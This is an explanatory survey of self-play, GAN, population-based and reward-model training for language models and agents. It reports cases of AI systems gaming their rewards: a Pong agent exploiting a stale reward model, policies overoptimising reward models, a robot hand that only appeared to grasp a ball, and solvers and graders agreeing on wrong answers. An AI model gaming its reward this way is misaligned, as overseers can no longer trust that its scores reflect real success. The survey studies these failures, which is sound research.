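### Language models that play zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the rules determine who wins, so neither player can benefit from a shared mistake about the result. SPIRAL trained language models through self-play at noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded these three games to 29 game families with 336 variants, most of them written by a language model.

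A program can run without errors and still apply the wrong rules. Li and colleagues therefore had a second model independently write each game from the same description, and rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. The reward code was fixed in advance, so the models writing the games could not alter it.

The learner first imitated a larger model's play and written reasoning (distillation), then improved by playing against itself. The self-play stage compared each result with what a player in that position could expect. For example, if the first player scores 0.6 on average, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, a win is 0.4 better than expected and a loss is 1.6 worse. When there are many variants, each comes up too rarely for its past results to give a reliable average, so Li and colleagues combined recent results with a prediction based on the other games.

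They tested the models on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. The table gives average scores, with the original model in the second column:

| Model | Before training | After distillation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
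| GLM-4 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The smallest model gained 17.0 points from distillation and only 2.4 from self-play. The larger model it learns from in distillation does not change, so most of the improvement did not come from an improving opponent. The gain from distillation depended on the larger model's written reasoning. When Li and colleagues removed that reasoning but kept the games and moves, the small model's score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score.

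Another control used the same teacher and the same amount of text but replaced the games with ordinary reasoning problems. The small Qwen model scored 60.8, slightly lower than with games, but Mistral-Nemo scored 53.7, considerably higher. Games are therefore a useful source of training data, but not always the best one.

The gains from distillation levelled off after about 1,000 recorded games when Li and colleagues added more play from the same 29 families of games. Adding new kinds of game helped more. Increasing the number of families from 4 to 23, with the amount of play held constant, raised the small model's average score from 59.1 to 63.5. In self-play that used SPIRAL's method of estimating the expected result, scores on the larger set of games usually peaked within 40 steps and then fell well below their starting point.

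### Language models that write their own environments

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further by training a model to keep writing new environments as it learned. As a designer, the model writes a small program that contains a task, its rules and a way of scoring it. The same model then acts as an agent and tries to complete the task. The environments range from puzzles to simulated software tools that the agent must use over several steps.

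SPADE has its task designer write a hint for each task and rewards the designer partly for how much the hint raises the agent's average score. In one example, the hint raised the score by 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65. Hints make little or no difference on tasks that are impossible or that the agent has already mastered, whereas a designer rewarded whenever the agent failed could simply write impossible tasks. The full reward also favours tasks that the agent completes between 40% and 60% of the time.

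Two further components keep the tasks varied and suitably difficult. The designer reads documents from a large collection of human writing before it creates an environment, and it has access to a memory of earlier environments that the agent found difficult but learnable. Liu and colleagues tested these parts on a 30-billion-parameter model, using eight benchmarks that were not part of training:

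| Training | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
| Environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory or designer training | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

The versions without the memory or the documents barely outperformed a fixed set of environments, even though their designer still learned alongside the agent. Having the designer learn was therefore not enough by itself. Without the documents, the designer once produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The incomplete versions reached their best scores about a quarter of the way through the 400-step run, while full SPADE remained strongest late in training.

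These comparisons do not isolate the value of training the designer, because the version with an untrained designer also lacked the memory, and the GPT-5.5 version had both a different author and a fixed set of tasks. SPADE's checks on its puzzles are also weaker than GameSmith's checks on its games. SPADE's checks confirm that a program runs, but the same model writes both the task and the code that scores it.

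The skills transferred best to tests that resembled the training environments. Scores rose by 14 to 18 points on three of the four sets of generated puzzles, 5.4 points on science, 4.1 on programming, and about 1 on competition mathematics. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on simulated tools instead, it gained 13.9 points on a benchmark of similar multi-step tasks and 3.6 on a less similar one.

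Four hundred steps are too few to show that such gains are open-ended, and the benchmarks measure a fixed set of abilities. Liu and colleagues also expect a ceiling, because the designer cannot write an environment more complex than its model can express. The average gain rose from 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 8.1 at 30 billion, which is consistent with a ceiling that depends on model size.

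## What stays fixed and what changes in GANs and population-based training?

SPADE's task designer had no correct set of tasks to copy, so nothing outside the training loop determined what its tasks should become. A GAN also trains two networks against each other, but its generator has a fixed collection of real data to imitate. In population-based training, many models compete to survive, but they may all be scored on a test that never changes. In both methods, the amount of competition is a poor guide to how much the target changes.

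### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimated probability that $x$ is real. Both networks train on the same score:

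$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over real data and then over generated samples. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. The scoring rule, made up of this formula and the real data, stays fixed.

The generator's effective objective depends on the current discriminator. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

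$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the real data and $p_g(x)$ is how often the generator produces it. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, then $D^*(x)$ is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The value of $D^*(x)$ falls as $p_g(x)$ rises, so a kind of output becomes less convincing as the generator makes more of it. This works like negative frequency-dependent selection. Suppose half the real photographs show cats and half show dogs, but the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs. The best discriminator then gives a cat a 36% chance of being real and a dog 83%, so the generator benefits from making more dogs. When it makes equal numbers of each, both get 50%.

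### A fixed anchor in theory

Suppose that the discriminator became perfect again after every change in the generator. Putting $D^*$ into the formula for $V$ leaves a function of the generator alone:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. In the cats and dogs example, $C$ is −1.18 when the generator makes 90% cats, −1.34 at 70% and −1.39 at 50%. The discriminator is different at each point, but the generator is descending one fixed curve, which is lowest where the generator's distribution exactly matches the real data.

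Rock–paper–scissors also has a fixed solution, but selection does not necessarily bring a population closer to it. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to that of the real data if both networks are flexible enough, the discriminator reaches its best at every step, and training adjusts the generator's distribution itself rather than the parameters of a network. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this last condition as updating the players directly in "function space".

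### Imperfect discriminators and mode collapse

Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Retraining the discriminator to perfection after each step would take too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit limited data. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated a few discriminator steps with one generator step, and in their experiments they used one of each. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that an imperfect discriminator gives only a lower bound on the distance to the real data. The generator can lower that bound without getting any closer to the real data.

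Developers also tend to change the generator's half of the formula. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator gives them almost no chance of being real, which makes $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the new formula is 99 times as steep with respect to the raw score that a standard discriminator converts into a probability. The solution is the same, but the two networks no longer have exactly opposite objectives.

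A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator. In the cats and dogs example, a discriminator frozen at the start rates every dog above every cat, so the generator's best reply is to make only dogs. If the discriminator were then updated perfectly, it would give a dog a 33% chance of being real and a cat 100%, and the generator's best reply would be to make only cats. The generator could switch back and forth forever without learning to make both.

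### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a simplified GAN with one parameter per network. The real data is always the number 0, and the generator always outputs a number $\theta$, so it should learn $\theta = 0$. The discriminator multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$, and a higher result means the input looks more fake.

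While $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator's slope keeps rising, which pushes $\theta$ down towards 0. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the negative side. As in the game $xy$, the pair circles the solution if the steps are infinitely small, and spirals outwards if both networks take finite steps at once. When Mescheder and colleagues updated the networks in turn, the pair stayed on a stable cycle.

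The circling continues because the discriminator gains nothing from having a slope of zero when the generator is right. Mescheder and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the discriminator's score:

$$R(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\psi^2$$

Any positive $\gamma$ makes training converge near the solution if the steps are small enough. With the standard GAN loss, the pair spirals inwards when $\gamma$ is below 1, and the rotation disappears at $\gamma = 1$. A larger penalty slows training, and at $\gamma = 2$ the final approach is about a quarter as fast as at $\gamma = 1$. Adding random noise to the real and generated data also makes training converge.

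A faster discriminator did not help in this example, even though the theory assumes a perfect one. Unless $\theta$ is already 0, a steeper slope always scores better, so there is no best discriminator. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant that limits the slope, converges if the discriminator trains to completion before each generator step. But developers usually give the discriminator a fixed number of steps for each generator step, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that this generally fails to converge in their example. The best slope jumps from one extreme to the other as $\theta$ passes 0, and a few steps are not enough for the discriminator to follow it.

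Earlier work had shown that GANs can converge near the solution without a penalty if the data is spread smoothly over the space of possible samples. Photographs are not spread this way, because almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalised training converges for such data too, if it starts close to the solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their experiments on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and on high-resolution celebrity faces, GANs without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while those with a version of the penalty trained stably.

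However, the two-parameter example does not reliably predict how every method will perform. A popular version of the Wasserstein GAN fails to converge in it but has worked well in practice.

### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Much recent adversarial training starts from a diffusion model, a generator that makes an image by starting with noise and removing it over many steps. This is slow, so developers use distillation to train a faster model that needs only one or a few steps. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) reports that GAN losses are common in this distillation.

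In *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, Zheng and Yang (2025) found that a GAN loss alone could turn a diffusion model into a one-step generator. They kept 85% of the model's parameters frozen and got strong results from only 200,000 images. This suggests that the diffusion model had already learned most of what it needed, so adversarial training had to add much less than it would in a GAN trained from scratch. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies a similar method to sound, alternating generator and discriminator updates after ordinary training.

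A common design in these systems also keeps most of the discriminator fixed, using a frozen copy of the diffusion model and training only small additional layers. The fixed target does not have to be real data. The two-step image generator learned to match images produced by a slower, eight-step model.

Even so, the two networks can adapt to each other in unhelpful ways. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) distilled large text-to-image models using a single adversarial loss and a discriminator that looked at a random mixture of image features. When the mixture stayed the same, the results got worse over a long run. They attribute this to the generator and discriminator adapting to that particular mixture. Drawing a new mixture from time to time solved the problem, and the one-step generators then scored better on a standard measure of image quality than the multi-step models they were distilled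 from. In this case, changing the mixture from outside kept the generator closer to its anchor.

### How population-based training works

A GAN has two networks with different jobs. Population-based training usually has many models doing the same job, and its original purpose was to choose their settings, such as the learning rate, which is the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a loop that every model goes through in parallel:

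1. The model trains by gradient descent with its own settings.
2. The system measures its performance.
3. Once the model has trained for long enough since its last change, the system compares it with the others.
4. If it is doing badly, it copies the parameters and settings of a better model. In one version, a model in the bottom 20% copies a random model from the top 20%.
5. The copied settings change at random, for example by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

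The performance measure in step 2 can differ from the loss in step 1. In a small example, the aim is to maximise $1.2 - (a^2 + b^2)$, starting from $a = b = 0.9$. One model's loss makes it reduce only $a$, and the other's only $b$. Trained separately, each scores 0.39. If the weaker model copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its training direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Copying accounts for most of the improvement, because a model that can reduce $b$ starts from a point where another has already reduced $a$.

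Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with training the same number of models separately, using randomly chosen settings. Population-based training raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of tasks in 3D environments, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. The gains came partly from changing the settings during training. In the 3D tasks, a model that used the final settings from the beginning did worse than one whose settings had changed along the way.

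### Why a population alone does not move the target

In these experiments, a model's score depended on its own parameters and the task, not on the other models. The score needed to survive rose as the population improved, but parameters that scored 60 at the start would still have scored 60 at the end. This resembles natural selection with constant fitness.

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a population of 45 GANs. Each generator trained against a discriminator that was also learning, but selection between the GANs used a score from a fixed, pretrained classifier. The method raised the best GAN's result on a separate, standard version of this score from 6.45 to 6.89.

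The settings can include part of the reward. In the Atari experiments, one setting was the weight on an internally generated reward relative to game points. Changing that weight changes what gradient descent optimises, even though the population still competes on the same game scores.

### Capture the flag and evolved rewards

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) let both levels change in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from each other's base and bring it home, and a player can tag an opponent to send them back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each game used a randomly generated map or one drawn from a large set. Teammates and opponents came from the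 same population and were usually of similar skill.

Agents that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a game, so the final result is little evidence of whether any one action helped. The agents also discounted later rewards by 1% per action, which makes a reward one minute away worth about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one.

Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. If $\rho_t$ is the event at time $t$ and $w_p$ gives agent $p$'s reward for it, the two levels of training maximise

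$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_t)\right] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \Pr(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount. Reinforcement learning changed the agent's behaviour to earn more internal reward. Population-based training changed the rewards themselves according to which agents won. From time to time, the system used the agents' ratings to estimate how a team of one agent would do against a team of another. The losing agent could then copy the other's network, rewards and settings. Each copied reward had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and the agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again.

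The rewards shifted over the 450,000 games of training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end. Stronger opponents may have made defence more valuable, or the agents may have needed less encouragement to pick up flags once they had learned how. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

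The evolved rewards seem to have helped. In a test where two agents collected flags with no opponents, agents whose rewards stayed at the game's standard points averaged 14 flags per match, while otherwise similar agents with evolved rewards averaged 23. A more complex network raised the average to 37.

The full agents also beat experienced human players, with a pair of agents capturing 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of humans. This was partly because agents hit their target with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted in about half the time. But they still won more often than humans when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their accuracy to a similar level.

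After six hours of playing on one fixed map, two professional game testers could consistently beat the agents by studying their preferred routes and avoiding them. When the maps changed from game to game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents could not adapt during these games, so a way of beating them on one map kept working.

### The resemblance to animal drives

This two-level arrangement resembles how selection shapes an animal's drives. An animal learns what to eat from rewards such as sweetness and pain, because its descendants would arrive much too late to teach it. Selection favours animals whose rewards tend to lead to descendants in the conditions they live in. Similarly, none of the 13 events was winning the game. An agent with too large a reward for picking up flags would keep chasing them when it should be defending. It would lose more often, and other agents' rewards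 would then tend to replace its own.

The outer target also changes, as it does for an animal with evolving rivals. An agent's chance of winning depends on the other 29 agents, so the rewards that work best against one generation of opponents may work less well against the next. The rules of the game and the aim of winning stay the same.

The comparison with natural selection has limits. The designers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad, whereas natural selection had no such list to start from. Each change only multiplied a reward by 0.8 or 1.2, so evolution could strengthen or weaken a reward but could not turn a penalty into a reward. An agent that copied another also received everything the other had learned, whereas children are not born with their parents' learned skills.

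### Populations of language models

Recent work with language models includes both fixed and moving targets. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used a fixed one. They trained eight copies of a model on problems whose answers a program could check, and compared the copies on a separate, constant set of problems. A copy that fell slightly behind the best got new settings, and one that fell far behind also took on a stronger copy's parameters. On a collection of logic puzzles, the average test accuracy of the eight models was as follows:

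| Training | Good initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Population, copying only | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Population, copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

The population mainly helped models that started with bad settings. When the settings were good from the start, the top model in the full population scored 78.1%, compared with 78.0% for the top model trained separately. The best settings still changed over time. Learning rates rose early and then fell, and models tended to make more attempts at each problem later in training. As in the earlier experiments, these changes made the models better at a fixed task.

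*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained four "teachers" to write programming problems for four "students". Each teacher and student was a small set of trainable parameters added to the same frozen language model. The reward formula, the same as Absolute Zero's, gave teachers the most for problems that their students rarely solved. Every ten steps, the system replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or combinations of the best. The ratings came from contests between teachers and students, so a teacher's rating depended on how good the current students were, but the program that checked the answers stayed the same throughout.

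The students' success rate rose and fell throughout training, whereas a single model trained with Absolute Zero soon levelled off, solving nearly all of its own problems. Castanyer and colleagues interpret the population's swings as an arms race. Cycling could also cause such swings, but the range of problems widened steadily, and the population did better than the single model on tests that were not part of the contest. Its members averaged 27.0% on a set of recent competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model, and 38.2% on mathematics, compared with 34.1%.

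Each member of the population received as much computation as the single model, so the population used considerably more. The population also had separate teachers and students, as well as selection among them. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from selection against a moving target.

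## What happens when the reward model is retrained during reinforcement learning?

The rewards of the capture-the-flag agents changed during training, but the rules of the game still determined who won. Nobody can write such rules for a helpful answer or a good summary, so developers train a reward model on judgements of outputs and use it as the scoring rule. If they retrain it while the learner is still training, the scoring rule itself changes, much as a GAN's discriminator changes what its generator is rewarded for. Whether the underlying target also changes depends on the judges, who may be people or models. Their preferences may stay steady or shift with what they see, or the grader may itself be learning from the system it grades.

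### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robotics and Atari games through three processes that ran at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. People watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one they prefer.
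3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model gives one clip a total of 2 and another a total of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. The Elo formula predicts the results of chess games from players' ratings in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to give a higher probability to the choices people made. The method needs little human work. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

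Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward from the early games. In this test, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, so its preferences never changed. The agent failed because the reward model wasn't updated as the agent's play changed.

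Language model developers adopted the same remedy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from the outputs of an untrained policy, few of which deserve a high reward, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves. But collecting new judgements for every round is slow and expensive.

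### Why a frozen reward model fails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when no new judgements are collected. Human comparisons were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices, and then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores. During this training, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

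This is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back where it began at about 2.72 times that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.72 and returns to zero when $d$ is 7.39.

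Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no benefit. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

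Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give a higher score to any longer answer. The policy will then learn to write answers longer than any in the data, even when the extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

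Refitting should help because the new comparisons include the overlong answers. If the policy travels the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 7.39$ from 0 to about 5.1. This estimate is based on the single-round experiments and assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because it implies that ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited gains. Even under these assumptions, refitting does not reduce errors caused by random noise in the reward model's scores.

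### Tracking a stable judgement

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model never changed, so the best possible policy didn't either. When the gold model is fixed, retraining the reward model changes the scoring rule, but only to correct its mistakes. Two successive reward models may score the same long answer differently because the earlier one had no data on answers of that length.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes this arrangement formally. In each round, the latest policies produce a large batch of answer pairs, and one fixed source of preferences judges them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a stronger "expert" model as the source. Every few hundred training steps, the expert grades answers from the current policy, the reward model trains on those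 grades, and training resumes from the current policy. The exact interval had little effect on the results.

People can fill the same role. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked an agent in a simulated world to build towers. They annotated the episodes, trained a reward model and a new agent, and repeated the cycle once. The second reward model learned from both the old and new episodes, so, as in fictitious self-play, later batches would tend to change the target less.

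Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out a second kind of overoptimisation, in which the judges' choices don't match what the judges want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. If the judges kept making this mistake, refitting the reward model on more of their choices would only reproduce it more accurately.

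*An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) uses the replicator equation to study biased judges. Two models each give an aligned or a misaligned answer, and a judge divides one point between them. When only one answer is aligned, it gets nearly all of the point. If the judge splits the point about evenly when the answers are both aligned or both misaligned, both models become aligned. Mattsson concludes that if the judge instead strongly favors one model, the other becomes misaligned.

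That conclusion depends on when the bias applies. Suppose that the judge gives 0.9 to an aligned answer and 0.1 to a misaligned one, but whenever the answers are of the same kind, the favoured model gets 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. Starting with both aligned, the payoffs lead them through four steps:

| Which model changes | Its new answer | Its payoff before | Its payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
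| Unfavoured | Misaligned | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Favoured | Misaligned | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Unfavoured | Aligned | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Favoured | Aligned | 0.1 | 0.95 |

Both models are then aligned again and the sequence restarts. With these payoffs the models cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, instead of settling where Mattsson's analysis places them. They do settle there if the judge shows the bias only when both answers are aligned. In either case, a misaligned answer sometimes gets a higher payoff than an aligned one would, even though the judge strongly prefers aligned answers in direct comparisons between the two. The judge is fixed in this model, so any movement comes from the models.

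### When the judgement shifts

The judges' preferences may also depend on what the policy has shown them. If an assistant becomes more cheerful because people preferred cheerful answers, those people may come to expect cheerfulness or get tired of it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of models that change the data on which developers later refit them. In their main example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Another of their examples is recommendations that shape people's preferences.

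A reward model does not act on people directly, but it shapes the policy, and people judge what the policy produces. Suppose that $\theta$ is how strongly a reward model favours cheerfulness. After seeing outputs from a policy trained on it, people want an average level of $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the effect of those outputs on their taste. Refitting the reward model to their new judgements gives

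$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$$

Starting from $\theta = 0$, the result depends on $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Successive values of $\theta$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Approaches 2 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 | Approaches about 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 | Diverges in ever wider swings |

People grow to like what they see when $\varepsilon$ is positive and tire of it when $\varepsilon$ is negative. The negative case resembles an advantage for rare types. Each refit multiplies the distance from $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ by $\varepsilon$, so the process settles only if $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1, which means that people's response is smaller than the change that caused it.

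Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated refitting converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. Neural networks generally don't have losses of this shape, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether refitting a real reward model will converge.

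Keeping old data can help here too. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that using data from earlier rounds makes refitting converge on a wider range of problems. In the example with $\varepsilon = -1.2$, fitting each new reward model to equal amounts of data from the last two rounds gives $\theta$ values of 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51. The swings shrink, and $\theta$ approaches 0.45.

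### Stable and optimal points

A model is at a stable point if refitting it on the data it produces returns the same model. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this happens at $\theta = 2$. An optimal point is a model with the lowest loss on the data that it itself produces. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is

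$$0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$$

and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. The stable point is $\theta = 0.25$, where the model predicts 75% and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal point is $\theta = 0.33$, where the model predicts 83% but the true chance is only 77%. The prediction is less accurate, yet the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the exaggeration makes the coin itself more predictable.

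A reward model could likewise have a lower error if the policy trained on it made people's preferences more uniform. Ordinary refitting does not optimize for this, because it takes the latest data as given and moves toward a stable point. But a developer who chose between whole training procedures by their final prediction error could select for it by accident. At a stable point, people who have seen the policy's outputs judge them as the reward model predicts, but the policy may still not be good.

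There is little evidence that this happens to reward models. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations only as an example, and their experiments simulate people who change their details to get a better decision from a classifier. Their theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two times produces the same data. People who have grown tired of cheerful answers may respond to them differently than they did at first, so the theory only approximately describes judges who remember earlier answers.

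### Graders that learn alongside the policy

A policy's training tasks can change while its reward model stays fixed. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* by rewriting the prompts as a language model trained, favouring those on which its best and worst answers had very different rewards. With one training method, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 51.6% to 60.1%.

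Other systems train the grader as well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes several from 2025 and 2026. CURE trains a model that writes programs alongside one that writes tests for them, Multi-Agent Evolve trains a problem-setter, a solver and a judge from the same base model, and EvoRubrics trains a policy against a model that writes the marking criteria. The danger is that the policy and grader can come to agree on something nobody wanted, as when R-Zero's solver rewards its own most common wrong answer.

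Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to let the grader improve while limiting this danger. Its name combines the Red Queen hypothesis with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. The team released the first version in June 2026 and revised it in October. The system searches for better versions of the code and instructions that surround a language model, for both the agents that do a task and the evaluators that grade them. It doesn't train a neural network.

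The search controls changes of evaluator in four steps:

1. It freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch, so every agent in that epoch faces the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, it tests new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
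4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades old agents again when the search returns to them.

The score in step 3 is the 5th percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the evidence. This is a cautious estimate, so a few lucky answers are not enough for a high score. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right scores about 0.53, while one that gets 75 of 100 right scores about 0.67.

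Replacing the evaluator changed which agents the search favoured. After each replacement, the ranking of existing agents shifted and never returned to its earlier order. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking hardly changed.

### Results and limits of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. They tested both on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, using the language model GPT-6 Astra with a high reasoning setting for the agent that edited the code and a low one for the agents that did the tasks. At the low setting, the new system's agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed search's agent and 68.8% for the model in a standard setup. However, the new system also had an evolving code reviewer, whose grades supplemented the benchmark's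 own tests. The gain may therefore come from having a reviewer at all rather than from replacing it.

Scientific papers have no tests to run, so there the writing agents depended on the evaluators. Four automated reviewers judged papers from the best writers that each search had found for about the same computation:

| Automated reviewer | Accepted from fixed search | Accepted from Red Queen Gödel Machine |
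|---|---|---|
| An existing reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 2% |
| One from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 43% |
| One from the fixed search | 64% | 81% |
| One from the Red Queen Gödel Machine | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The gains with outside reviewers suggest that the writer did more than learn the quirks of its own evaluator. But acceptance varied greatly between reviewers, and no human experts judged the papers.

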